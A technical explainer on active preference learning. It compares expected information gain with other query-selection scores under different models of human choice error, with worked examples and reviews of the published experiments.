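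The first two rows differ only in how the robot chose its questions, so comparing them is the fairest test of the score. The differences were statistically significant, though the test was small, with 50 answers in all. The last row shows that well-chosen questions can't make up for a reward model that is unable to express what people want.

In the team's simulations of driving and throwing tasks, information gain also did better than random questions, but the result depended on the test set. Most randomly generated motions are dull, such as a car that barely moves, so the team tested on a deliberately varied set. They warned that random questions could look as good or better on a set full of dull motions.

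The formula printed in the mini-golf paper contains a mistake, which Bıyık repeats in the 2022 thesis. Its first term gives the person's combined error a variance of 2σ², where σ is the size of the error for one option, but its second term uses σ². With σ = 1, the printed formula gives a score of 0.24 bits to a pair whose gap is known to be exactly 2, although the robot could learn nothing from the answer. Using 2σ² in both terms corrects the mistake. If the experiments used the printed version, they gave too high a score to pairs whose answers the robot could already predict.

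*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same one-dimensional score to the vibrations of a game controller. Each vibration varies in intensity, the balance between two motors, the rhythm of the pulses and the length of each pulse relative to the gap between pulses. Thirteen people each compared 40 pairs, which took about 13 minutes, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The system treats unsure answers as noisier when it updates the posterior. Because a person's confidence isn't known in advance, the system assumes a fixed level of noise when choosing the question.

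Each participant compared four further pairs, and the fitted model predicted 92.3% of their choices. These tests were fairly easy, since three of the four paired the vibration that the model ranked highest with a clearly lower-ranked one. Zhang and colleagues also had no comparison group with random questions, so the study shows that the whole system works but not how much the score contributes. Both this system and the mini-golf robot use the Laplace method, and neither study measured how much information the method lost.

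### Using the Bradley–Terry model instead

Zhang and colleagues write the expected answer noise as an average over one normally distributed variable instead of using the closed form. The Bradley–Terry model requires this for both terms because neither average has an exact formula when the probabilities follow a logistic curve.

An integral over one variable is easy to compute numerically. The learner takes a grid of possible gaps, calculates the chance of choosing A and the entropy of the answer at each gap, and averages each quantity over the grid, weighted by the height of the gap's bell curve. For the pair with a mean gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, thirteen evenly spaced gaps from −10 to 14 give the score to within about 0.001 bits. With β = 1, the predicted-answer entropy is 0.86 bits and the expected answer noise is 0.45 bits, so the score is 0.41 bits.

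This is well below the 0.56 bits from the probit formula, mainly because a person with β = 1 makes more errors than the probit model assumes, rather than because the curves have different shapes. The two curves match most closely when β is about 1.7, and at that value the Bradley–Terry score is 0.55 bits.

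## How does the assumed human error change which comparison wins?

To score a comparison, a learner has to assume a model of how people make mistakes. The pair with a mean gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 scored 0.56 bits under the probit model but 0.41 bits under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Changing the error model can also reverse the order of the candidates, even with the same posterior, which could not happen if every score shrank by the same proportion.

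### One posterior, two winners

Suppose a learner is choosing between two pairs. For pair X, half the posterior probability is on values of w that favour option A by 0.5, and half is on values that favour option B by 0.5. For pair Y, 80% of the probability is on values that favour A by 4, and 20% is on values that favour B by 4. The table gives the EIG of each pair, in bits, under five assumptions about human error.

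| Assumed error | Pair X (50/50, gaps ±0.5) | Pair Y (80/20, gaps ±4) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.018 |
| β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| β = 6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| β = 20 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 10% errors on every pair | 0.53 | 0.36 |

At β = 1, Y gives about fourteen times as much information as X. The learner can't predict the answer to X at all, but a person would pick the better option only 62% of the time in X, compared with 98% in Y, so the answer to X gives little information about w. At β = 20, people hardly ever err on either pair, and X gives more information because the learner could already guess the answer to Y correctly four times out of five. The two pairs give equal information at a β of about 6.

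In the last row, X wins again even though people make many mistakes. Mistakes hurt X at β = 1 because the Bradley–Terry model concentrates them on pairs with small gaps. X doesn't have that disadvantage when every pair has the same error rate. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs people get wrong as well as how often.

### The two limits of β

As β grows, the chance of choosing the better option approaches 1 for every w with a non-zero gap. The expected answer noise therefore approaches 0, and the EIG approaches the predicted-answer entropy, h(share of the posterior that favours A). The best pair is then the one that splits the posterior most evenly, regardless of the size of the gap.

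How large β must be depends on the pair. A continuous posterior always includes some gaps close to zero, where people still make errors. For large β, the expected answer noise is about 4.75/β bits times the gap's probability density at zero. If the gap is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3, the noise is about 0.03 bits at β = 20. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is about ten times as large.

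As β shrinks, a different quantity takes over. The derivation is easiest in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). It takes four steps:

1. When β × gap is small, the chance of choosing A is about 1/2 + β × gap/4.
2. Near the middle of the entropy curve, h(1/2 + d) is about ln 2 − 2d² nats.
3. The predicted-answer entropy is therefore about ln 2 − β² × (mean gap)²/8, and the expected answer noise is about ln 2 − β² × (mean of gap²)/8.
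4. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance:

EIG ≈ β² × variance of the gap / 8 nats

In bits, this is 0.18 × β² × variance. Pair X has a variance of 0.25, so the formula gives 0.045 bits at β = 1, close to the exact value of 0.044. Pair Y has a variance of 10.24, so it is about forty times as informative as X when β is small.

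The mean gap has dropped out of the formula, so it no longer matters how evenly the pair splits the posterior. A pair with equally likely gaps of +1 and +9 scores the same in this limit as a pair with gaps of −4 and +4, even though every plausible w favours A in the first pair. But the distance between the options matters a lot, because with a linear reward, doubling every difference between their features doubles every gap and quadruples the variance. A learner that assumes people's answers are very noisy will therefore show options that are as far apart as possible along the combination of features whose weight is most uncertain.

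### Errors that ignore the gap

The fixed 10% error rate in the table is a special case of the model in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017). In that model, the person has a true favourite among the options, but the learner receives it through a noisy channel that sometimes changes the answer. A matrix P describes the channel, with a row for each possible true favourite that lists the probability of each answer. For two options and 10% errors, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

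Let u be the list of the learner's probabilities that each option is the favourite. The score is then

EIG = h(uᵀP) − uᵀh(P)

The first term is the predicted-answer entropy, because uᵀP is the learner's prediction of the answer. In the second term, h(P) lists each row's entropy, and weighting these entropies by u gives the expected answer noise. For pair Y, u is (0.8, 0.2), so the learner predicts A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits. Both rows have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so subtracting the second term leaves 0.36 bits. The calculation does not use the size of the gap.

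When errors are symmetric like this, the second term is the same for every pair, so ranking pairs by EIG is the same as ranking them by predicted-answer entropy alone. Houlsby and colleagues point out that maximum entropy sampling, which uses only the first term, was designed for problems with this kind of constant noise and fails when some answers are noisier than others.

The largest score that any u can achieve is the channel capacity. With symmetric errors and m options, the best u gives each option the same probability, and the capacity is log₂ m minus the entropy of one row. For two options and 10% errors, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Pallone and colleagues explain this number by treating a person with a 10% error rate as someone who reports their true favourite 80% of the time and picks at random otherwise, since half of the random picks are right. A learner that could tell which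 answers were random would gain 0.8 bits per question on average, 0.27 bits more than one that can't.

### Why greedy questioning is then optimal

Greedy questioning is not guaranteed to be optimal in general, because a slightly worse question now might make better ones possible later. Pallone and colleagues prove that it is optimal with a fixed channel, provided that the learner can always build a question with the ideal u. No question can give more information than the channel's capacity, whatever the earlier answers were, so K questions can give at most K times the capacity. A greedy learner that achieves the capacity every time reaches this limit, so no plan can do better, however far ahead it looks.

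The learner can always build such a question if errors are symmetric and it can vary the options' features continuously in every direction. With two options and a linear reward, let q be the share of the posterior that favours A for any given difference in features. Reversing the difference swaps the options, so the share becomes 1 − q. If the learner gradually rotates the difference from its original direction to the reverse, the share changes smoothly from q to 1 − q and must pass through one half.

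This argument can fail when one kind of error is more likely than the other. If someone always answers A when they prefer A, but mistakenly answers A 20% of the time when they prefer B, the most informative question is one where they have a 56% chance of preferring A. But if the posterior is a bell curve centred on zero, as many priors are, every comparison splits it in half, so no such question is available. The loss in this example is small, because an even split gives 0.610 bits instead of 0.618.

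A fixed menu of options also rules out perfectly even splits, but a nearly even split loses little information. With 10% errors, a 60/40 split still gives 0.51 of the possible 0.53 bits. Pallone and colleagues simulated people choosing between physics papers from a collection of 13,108, with the learner considering 15 random papers for each question. Uncertainty fell at a steady rate, reasonably close to the optimum.

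The greedy rule's weak point is its error model, because the rule is optimal only if people can tell very similar options apart as reliably as very different ones. In the proof, the learner gets the second option by moving any distance from the first in the chosen direction, so the two can be almost identical. If every ideal speed for the plate-carrying robot from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, asking about 4.9 against 5.1 would be a perfect question under a fixed 10% error rate, giving 0.53 bits. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the same question gives less than 0.01 bits.

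### Reliability that depends on distance

Other models lie between these two, with reliability that depends on how far apart the options are. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) represents the items and the person as points in one space, with the person preferring nearer items. The reward gap between items p and q is the squared distance from the person to q minus the squared distance to p. This equals twice the distance between the items, times the person's distance from the dividing line halfway between them. A number k replaces β and can differ from pair to pair.

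The three settings differ in how k depends on the distance between the items. The constant setting uses the same k for every pair. The normalised setting divides k by twice the distance between the items, so that only the person's distance from the dividing line matters. The decaying setting multiplies k by exp(−2 × distance between the items). The table shows how often a person who is 1 unit from the dividing line would choose the nearer item, with the settings scaled to agree for items 0.5 apart.

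| Noise setting | Items 0.1 apart | Items 0.5 apart | Items 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| Normalised | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Decaying | 61% | 73% | 55% |

The constant setting is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and favours far-apart items. Under the decaying setting, people are most reliable when the items are 0.5 apart and become less reliable as the distance shrinks or grows from there.

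Canal and colleagues also propose a simpler rule that approximates EIG, which they call "equiprobable, max-variance". It picks the pair with the highest value of

standard deviation of (k × gap) − λ × |predicted chance of choosing A − 1/2|

where λ is a positive number that sets the balance between the two parts. The parts match the two limits of β: the first rewards a wide spread of gaps, which is what matters when people are noisy, and the second penalises uneven splits, which matter most when people are accurate.

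They justify the first part with a lower bound. Let s be the standard deviation of k × gap. For the posteriors that this model produces, and for any c between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − c of the probability lies on values of k × gap whose absolute value exceeds c × s/2. If the pair also splits the predictions evenly, each of those values contributes at least 1 − h(f(c × s/2)) bits, where f is the Bradley–Terry curve. The EIG is therefore at least (1 − c) × (1 − h(f(c × s/2))). With the best choice of c, this bound rises towards 1 bit as s grows, but it is loose. At s = 10 it guarantees about 0.31 bits, whereas a bell-shaped posterior would give about 0.81.

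To test the rule, Canal and colleagues built a map of 10,000 foods from nearly a million human similarity judgements, then simulated people with random ideal points. Over 80 questions, their rule located these points about as accurately as EIG did. A version that takes less computation, and only checks whether the dividing line passes near the centre of the posterior, did about as well. All three were more accurate than choosing pairs at random.

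The team also tested a version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm that asks each question several times and takes the majority answer, but still picks pairs as if answers were error-free. They added a step to estimate the person's location from the answers. Surprisingly, random pairs did better than this algorithm when the learner interpreted the answers with a proper model of error. The comparison is a little unfair because Jamieson and Nowak designed their method to rank items, not to locate a person. Still, the result suggests that interpreting noisy answers properly can matter more than choosing pairs cleverly.

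### When both extremes are hard to judge

People might find it hard to compare options that have almost nothing in common. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this idea into what they call a confidence-aware response model. They suppose that a person perceives the squared distance to each item with an error proportional to that squared distance, so remote items are blurrier. The chance of choosing p over q becomes f(z), where

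z = (D_q − D_p) / (σ₀ × √(D_q² + D_p²))

Here D_p and D_q are the squared distances from the person to the two items, and σ₀ sets the overall level of noise.

Dividing the top and bottom by D_q shows that only the ratio of the two distances matters. Someone who is 1 unit from p and 2 units from q is as reliable as someone who is 10 and 20 units away. People choose almost at random when the ratio is close to one, which happens when the items are nearly identical or when both are roughly equally far from what the person wants. But if two items are far apart and one is close to the person's ideal, the model predicts a very reliable answer, so a wide separation does not in itself make answers less reliable.

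If noise grows with the items' distance from the person's ideal, widely separated pairs become less useful. To make the answer unpredictable, the learner centres the pair on its best guess of the ideal, with one item on each side, so moving the items apart moves both away from the person. Nadagouda and colleagues show that the items should be separated along the direction in which the learner is most uncertain. They roughly estimate the best distance from the centre to each item as the square root of the posterior's total variance. In a four-dimensional space where the learner's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension, the total variance is 1, so the items should be about 2 units apart. Once the standard deviations fall to 0.1, the items should be only about 0.4 apart. Under constant noise, the learner would instead place them as far apart as the space allows. The rough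 estimate ignores σ₀, so in practice the team searches numerically for the best distance.

They tested the method in three settings:

- **Synthetic data.** Pairs built by the method located simulated people more accurately than randomly built pairs. A rival method for building pairs did about as well at σ₀ = 0.001 but worse at σ₀ = 0.1, though its designers had a different noise model in mind.
- **Summaries of Reddit posts.** The learner could only ask about pairs that a real annotator had already judged, 1,874 of them for the main example. A shortcut that computed EIG for only a fraction of the pairs predicted preferences about as well as computing it for all of them, and took much less time.
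- **Robot tuning.** The learner adjusted three settings that control how a simulated wheeled robot follows a path. Building pairs gave the lowest tracking errors, although picking from a list of candidates sometimes came close.

These results support the fast search. They provide little evidence about whether people err as the model describes, because none of the experiments compared the model with constant noise. In the robot test, a program gave the answers, and it became *more* reliable as the difference in tracking error grew, with no penalty for very different options.

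### Asking people how sure they are

People can also report their own reliability. In Zhang and colleagues' study of game-controller vibrations, the system converted each confidence rating, from 1 to 5, into a noise level: 9.0 for "very unsure", then 3.35, 1.7, 0.66 and finally 0.01 for "very sure". The team set these values using pilot studies and simulations.

The values strongly affect the update. Suppose the gap is either +1 or −1. Under the probit model, an answer of A with a rating of 4 is about 14 times more likely if the gap is +1 than if it is −1. With a rating of 1, it is only 1.2 times as likely, so the posterior barely moves. With a rating of 5, the system treats the answer as almost error-free, so a mistake made with high confidence would be hard to undo.

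Because the system uses one fixed noise level when choosing pairs, it does not favor pairs that people are likely to feel sure about. A learner could instead predict the confidence rating for each pair and average over the possible values. If people feel unsure mainly when two vibrations are almost equally pleasant, a low rating also suggests a small difference in pleasantness, but the system uses it only to trust the answer less.

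People also use rating scales differently. Giving a rating of 3 instead of 4 multiplies the assumed noise by 2.6, so two people with the same preferences and the same doubts could produce quite different posteriors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adapting the conversion to each person.

### When β is unknown

Most learners don't know how consistent a person is, and comparisons alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward. Houlsby and colleagues rescale the reward so that the noise level is 1, which is legitimate but moves the assumption about human error into the prior. Multiplying β by 20 has the same effect as multiplying the prior variance of the rewards by 400. A learner that fixes the scale of the reward, for instance by capping the length of the weight vector, still has to choose β or learn it from the answers.

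To learn β, the learner can include it in the posterior. It then has to decide whether information about β counts. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the score for models with nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that affect the answers but are of no interest in themselves. With β as the nuisance parameter, it is

EIG about w = H(average of p(y | w, β) over w and β) − average over w of H(average of p(y | w, β) over β)

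In the second term, the learner averages over the values of β that are plausible for a given w, then takes the entropy. This entropy therefore includes uncertainty about how careful the person is.

For pairs X and Y, suppose now that β is equally likely to be 1 or 20, whatever w is. In pair X, a person with a given w picks the better option 62% of the time if β is 1 and practically always if β is 20. The average is 81%, and a choice with that probability has an entropy of 0.70 bits, so X gives 0.30 bits about w. Y gives 0.66 bits and wins. If the learner also counted information about β, X would score 0.52 bits, which is 0.22 bits too high if only w matters.

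A learner that fixes β at the wrong value can ask the wrong question and then misread the answer. Suppose it assumes β = 20 when the person's true β is 1. It picks X, expecting a full bit of information. The person chooses the worse option 38% of the time, and each time the learner becomes 99.995% sure that the truth lies in the wrong half of the posterior. It then has no reason to repeat the question, which would now score less than 0.001 bits. On average, asking the question lowers the log probability that the learner gives to the truth by about 4.5 bits.

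The opposite mistake is much milder. If the learner assumes β = 1 and the true value is 20, it picks Y and gains 0.70 bits, nearly all of the 0.72 that a correct update would give, but it misses the full bit that X could have provided. In this example, it is far safer to overestimate human error than to underestimate it.

There is little direct evidence about what happens when the noise model is wrong. Canal and colleagues ran simulations in which people's errors followed a bell curve while the learner assumed the Bradley–Terry form. In one of these, the learner also used the decaying setting when the normalised one was correct. Every method became less accurate, but EIG and its two approximations still beat the others. The team had fitted the overall noise level to the human similarity judgements in both the true and the assumed model, so the learner had the wrong form of error but probably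 roughly the right error rate. The simulations therefore don't test the more dangerous mistake of greatly overestimating β.

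## How do the rival scores differ?

Many learners choose comparisons with a simpler score than EIG. Five such scores are common, and for a two-way comparison a learner can compute them all from the same few quantities. Let p be the chance that a person with a given w chooses A, and let p̄ be the average of p over the posterior. Then EIG is h(p̄) minus the average of h(p) over the posterior.

| Score | Formula for a two-way comparison | What it leaves out |
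|---|---|---|
| Predicted-answer entropy | h(p̄) | The expected answer noise |
| Volume removal | 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² | The expected answer noise |
| Committee votes | v(1 − v), where v is the share of the posterior that favours A | How reliably a person with each w would answer |
| Ensemble variance | Average of (p − p̄)² | The extra value of the same spread when p̄ is near 0 or 1 |
| D-optimal design | ½ log(1 + β² p̂(1 − p̂) × variance of the gap), where p̂ is p at the best estimate of w | The one-bit limit, and the uncertainty about p |

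### Scores that leave out the noise

Predicted-answer entropy is the first term of expected information gain (EIG). EIG can't exceed this entropy, as Smith and Gal (2018) note in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, so a pair whose answer the learner can confidently predict always has a low EIG. But a pair can have high entropy and still have a low EIG. If the learner already knows that two options are nearly tied, it can't confidently predict the answer, but it would learn little from it. Smith and Gal give the similar example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

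Some learners don't average over w. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, describe a version for language models that uses a single trained reward model to pick the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. With only one w, this learner cannot distinguish a known near-tie from a contested comparison.

Volume removal instead measures how much total probability would be lost if Bayes' rule were applied without its rescaling step. The total would fall from 1 to p̄ after the answer A, and to 1 − p̄ after B. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* to learn how people want a car to drive. Their method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

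Answer A has probability p̄ and removes a volume of 1 − p̄, while answer B has probability 1 − p̄ and removes p̄. The expected volume removed is therefore 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is equivalent to the formula in the table. With more than two options, the expected volume removed is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the average choice probabilities.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a more cautious form of volume removal, which maximises the volume removed by whichever answer removes less. For two options, that volume is the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄. Both forms of volume removal and h(p̄) are highest at p̄ = 0.5 and fall steadily on either side, so all three rank two-way comparisons in the same order.

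Expected volume removed and entropy can rank comparisons differently when there are more than two options. If the average choice probabilities for three options are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the expected volume removed is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If they are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the expected volume removed is lower, at 0.465, but the entropy is higher, at 1.18 bits.

### Why identical options maximise volume removal

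In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a learner can maximise volume removal by showing the same option several times. In the proof, K is the number of options and p̄_y is the average probability of choosing option y.

1. The K average probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of (p̄_y − 1/K)² equals the sum of p̄_y² minus 1/K.
2. A sum of squares is never negative, so the sum of p̄_y² is at least 1/K. The expected volume removed is therefore at most 1 − 1/K.
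3. Identical options have equal rewards under every w, so the person chooses each with probability 1/K. The expected volume removed is then exactly 1 − 1/K, the maximum.

The same question has an EIG of zero, the lowest possible value. EIG is the predicted-answer entropy minus the expected answer noise, and both are log₂ K bits here because the answer is just as uncertain under every w.

With two identical options, each answer removes half of the remaining volume, so ten answers remove 99.9% of it without changing the posterior. Choosing questions greedily is guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume as the best plan, but this guarantee is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot learns, as Bıyık and colleagues conceded in 2020, because it concerns the distribution before rescaling.

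This proof uses the 2019 paper's formula for calculating the score from samples, which averages each choice probability over w and then squares it. The proof printed in the paper squares first and then averages. The result, 1 minus the average of the summed squares, measures only how noisy the person's answers are. Identical options maximise both quantities, so the theorem holds either way. But Bıyık and colleagues also state that volume removal rates a known near-tie and an evenly contested comparison with reliable answers as equally good, which is true only if the averaging comes first. With the printed expression, the contested comparison would score close to zero.

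The theorem also assumes that the answer probabilities add up to 1. Bıyık and Sadigh sped up their sampling by replacing the choice probability with a simpler formula that equals 1 whenever the chosen option is at least as good as the other. If a learner also used this formula in the score, identical options would remove no volume.

Volume removal still worked reasonably well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation, since the search often stops at a local maximum, which can be a more informative question than the global one. However, *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library with several of these scores, reports that volume removal often shows people two very similar motions. Participants in the 2019 user study found volume removal's questions harder than those chosen by EIG.

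### Votes and ensembles

Query by committee, a method from 1992, draws several values of w from the posterior. Each value counts as a vote for the option it ranks higher, and the learner picks the pair with the most even split. If v is the share of votes for one option, the score v(1 − v) is the variance of the votes.

If the person comparing options never errs, committee votes rank pairs in the same order as expected information gain (EIG). If the person sometimes errs, the size of the reward gap is also useful information, but a vote count leaves it out. A pair with gaps of ±0.5 can therefore score as high as one with gaps of ±4. Small committees also produce few distinct scores. With three members, the vote is either unanimous or two to one, so all contested pairs tie.

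Ensemble variance uses the models' probabilities directly instead of turning them into votes. An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models, which serve as a rough sample from the posterior. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues chose pairs by the variance of an ensemble's predictions. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. They didn't specify whether the predictions were probabilities or votes.

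With probabilities, ensemble variance is closely related to EIG. The link takes four steps:

1. Write p as p̄ + d, where d is the difference between the prediction of one w and the average prediction. The average of d is zero.
2. When d is small, h(p) is about h(p̄) + slope × d − d²/(2p̄(1 − p̄)) nats, where the slope is that of the entropy curve at p̄.
3. Averaging over w removes the slope term and turns d² into the variance of p.
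4. Subtracting the result from h(p̄) gives

EIG ≈ Var(p) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)) nats

The two scores therefore agree closely when all the candidate pairs have similar average predictions and the disagreement is small. Otherwise, the denominator can make them differ. Suppose two equally likely values of w give A probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 for one pair, and 0.85 and 0.95 for another. The variance is 0.0025 for both pairs, but the EIG is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.021 bits for the second. The same difference in probability is more informative near 0 or 1, where a surprising answer is stronger evidence.

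Smith and Gal derived a simpler version of this link to explain why variance had worked well for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Their approximation for two options is 2 × Var(p) nats. This matches the formula above at p̄ = 0.5 but is too low by a factor of about 2.8 at p̄ = 0.9.

Ensemble variance also has an exact link to volume removal:

2 × Var(p) = 2p̄(1 − p̄) − average of 2p(1 − p)

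The first term on the right is the expected volume removed, and the second measures the answer noise on the same scale. So, up to a factor of two, ensemble variance is volume removal minus the noise, just as EIG is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the noise. Pairs known to be nearly tied score zero on both.

"Disagreement" can refer to any of these scores or to something else. *APReL* uses the word for a rule that selects different values of w, uses a planner to find the best motion under each, and then shows the person those motions.

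### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers change as w changes. With a linear reward, let x be the list of differences between the features of A and B, so that the gap is the weighted sum w·x. The Fisher information of one comparison is the matrix

β² p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

where x xᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of x. Comparisons contribute more information when the options have very different features and when the answer is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues compare an easily predicted answer to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

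Fisher information from separate comparisons adds up. With enough data, the posterior is roughly Gaussian, and the inverse of the total information approximates its covariance matrix, which describes the learner's uncertainty about every combination of weights. D-optimal design picks the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the total information, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Other designs summarise the covariance matrix differently. A-optimal design, for example, minimises the sum of the weights' variances.

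The link to EIG follows from the entropy of a bell curve:

1. Let S be the covariance matrix of the current posterior. After one more comparison, the inverse covariance is about S⁻¹ + β² p̂(1 − p̂) × x xᵀ, where p̂ is the chance of choosing A at the best estimate of w.
2. The entropy of a bell curve is a constant minus half the logarithm of the determinant of its inverse covariance.
3. Because x xᵀ changes the matrix in only one direction, the determinant grows by a factor of exactly 1 + β² p̂(1 − p̂) × xᵀSx.
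4. The quantity xᵀSx is the posterior variance of the gap, so the entropy falls by

½ ln(1 + β² p̂(1 − p̂) × variance of the gap) nats

Kirsch and Gal (2022) derive the general version, for any number of questions, in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*.

The D-optimal gain and EIG are about equal when the variance of the gap is small. In that case ln(1 + z) is about z, so the D-optimal gain is about β² p̂(1 − p̂) × variance of the gap / 2. For EIG, the chance of choosing A changes with the gap at a rate of βp(1 − p), so Var(p) is about β²p²(1 − p)² × variance of the gap. Dividing by 2p(1 − p), as in the ensemble formula, gives the same expression. At p = 0.5 it becomes β² × variance of the gap / 8, the formula for a very noisy person.

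The scores separate as the learner becomes more uncertain. This table shows both for a gap with a bell-shaped posterior centred on zero, with β = 1:

| Standard deviation of the gap | D-optimal gain (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 0.81 |

A two-way answer can't provide 2.35 bits on average. The bell-curve approximation allows such a value because it treats the answer as a measurement of the gap rather than a report of which option won. This doesn't affect the ranking of pairs whose mean gap is zero, since both scores rise with the gap's standard deviation. It can affect the ranking when the mean gaps differ. If the mean gap is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, the answer looks almost certain under the best estimate of w, so the D-optimal gain is only 0.016 bits. The EIG is about 0.12 bits because it also accounts for values of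 w that make the gap small or negative.

Kirsch and Gal warn that the bell-curve approximation can be arbitrarily bad, particularly when there is little data or the posterior has several peaks. The formula also predicts the same drop in entropy whichever answer the person gives, even though a surprising answer can make the entropy rise.

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to the final layer of a language model's reward model, where the reward is linear. Their basic version counts only the information from the new comparisons, so it may select comparisons that measure a combination of weights already estimated well. A "past-aware" version adds the Fisher information from earlier answers, which brings it closer to EIG. They also describe two simpler rules, one that drops the factor p̂(1 − p̂) and uses only how varied the features are, and another that picks the pair with the largest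 estimated reward gap. Their tests on language-model data compare how many labels these rules need.

### Houlsby's comparison of nine methods

Houlsby and colleagues tested EIG, in its BALD form, against eight other methods in 2011. These included random selection, predicted-answer entropy, votes by committees of 2 and 100 members, and two decision-theoretic methods, which choose questions to reduce expected prediction errors instead of uncertainty about w. The tests used three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets and three preference datasets.

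Predicted-answer entropy and committee votes, neither of which accounts for noise, did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy did as well as BALD on another artificial dataset, a kind of checkerboard with no noise for BALD to subtract.

Entropy also matched BALD on many of the real datasets. Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise, but they didn't measure the noise separately.

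The classification tests were compared by how many more data points each method needed than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance achieved with the full pool of data. Every other method needed more on average. The closest was a decision-theoretic method, with a median of 1.4 extra points, but it took much longer to run and had access to the test cases in advance. Entropy and committee votes were also close, though BALD needed fewer points on at least three quarters of the datasets.

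BALD also clearly beat random selection on the preference datasets, but these were ordinary numerical datasets converted into comparisons, so the answers didn't come from people. Entropy and BALD are nearly equal on clean data, but they may not be on human choices, which are noisier when the options are close in reward.

### The 2023 offline benchmark

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulated control tasks to compare information gain with disagreement, which they defined as the vote variance v(1 − v). Their learner chose pairs of short clips from existing recordings, trained reward models on the answers, and then learned a behaviour from the same recordings.

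The experiments focused on five tasks in which a made-up constant reward led to poor behaviour, so that learning the reward mattered. The table shows how well the final behaviour performed when an ensemble represented the learner's uncertainty. A score of 100 matches training on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Random pairs | Vote variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
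| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Vote variance did best on three of the five tasks, and Shin and colleagues recommended it. They also wrote that it beat random pairs on all five, but their results for merging traffic contradict this.

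Each figure is an average of only three runs. When the team recalculated the averages with less weight on extreme runs, the kitchen result reversed, and vote variance scored 138.5 against 102.8 for information gain. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, did worse than an ensemble in the main tests but better with a different algorithm for learning the behaviour.

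The simulated answers also favoured committee votes. A program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and in this error-free case votes and EIG rank pairs identically. But the information score assumed Bradley–Terry errors, so it marked pairs down for noise that did not exist. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about which score works better when people make mistakes. In a small pilot with six people, vote variance again did best on the medium maze, but the learner could choose only from 100 random comparisons that each person had already answered.

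## Which scores pick near-ties, and which pick clear-cut comparisons?

Some researchers advise learners to ask about near-ties, and others advise against it. Much of the disagreement arises because "near-tie" can mean either a pair for which the learner can't predict the answer or a pair whose options the person values about equally.

The plate-carrying robot can't predict its owner's choice between 3 and 7 metres per second, or between 4.9 and 5.1, but only the second choice is hard for every possible owner. This makes both "near-tie" and "clear-cut" ambiguous, because a choice can be easy for the person making it even when the learner can't predict the answer.

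### Four comparisons and four scores

The next table shows four scores for a known near-tie, a known clear-cut comparison and two contested comparisons. In each contested comparison, two equally likely values of w favour different options by the same amount. β is 1 throughout, and p is the probability of choosing A given w.

| Score | Known near-tie (gap 0) | Known clear-cut (gap 4) | Strongly contested (gaps ±4) | Weakly contested (gaps ±0.5) |
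|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-answer entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume removal | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance of p | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.015 |
| EIG (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Of the four comparisons, predicted-answer entropy is low only for the one known to be clear-cut. It is equally high for the other three, although their answers give 0, 0.87 and 0.04 bits of information. Volume removal ranks the four comparisons the same way.

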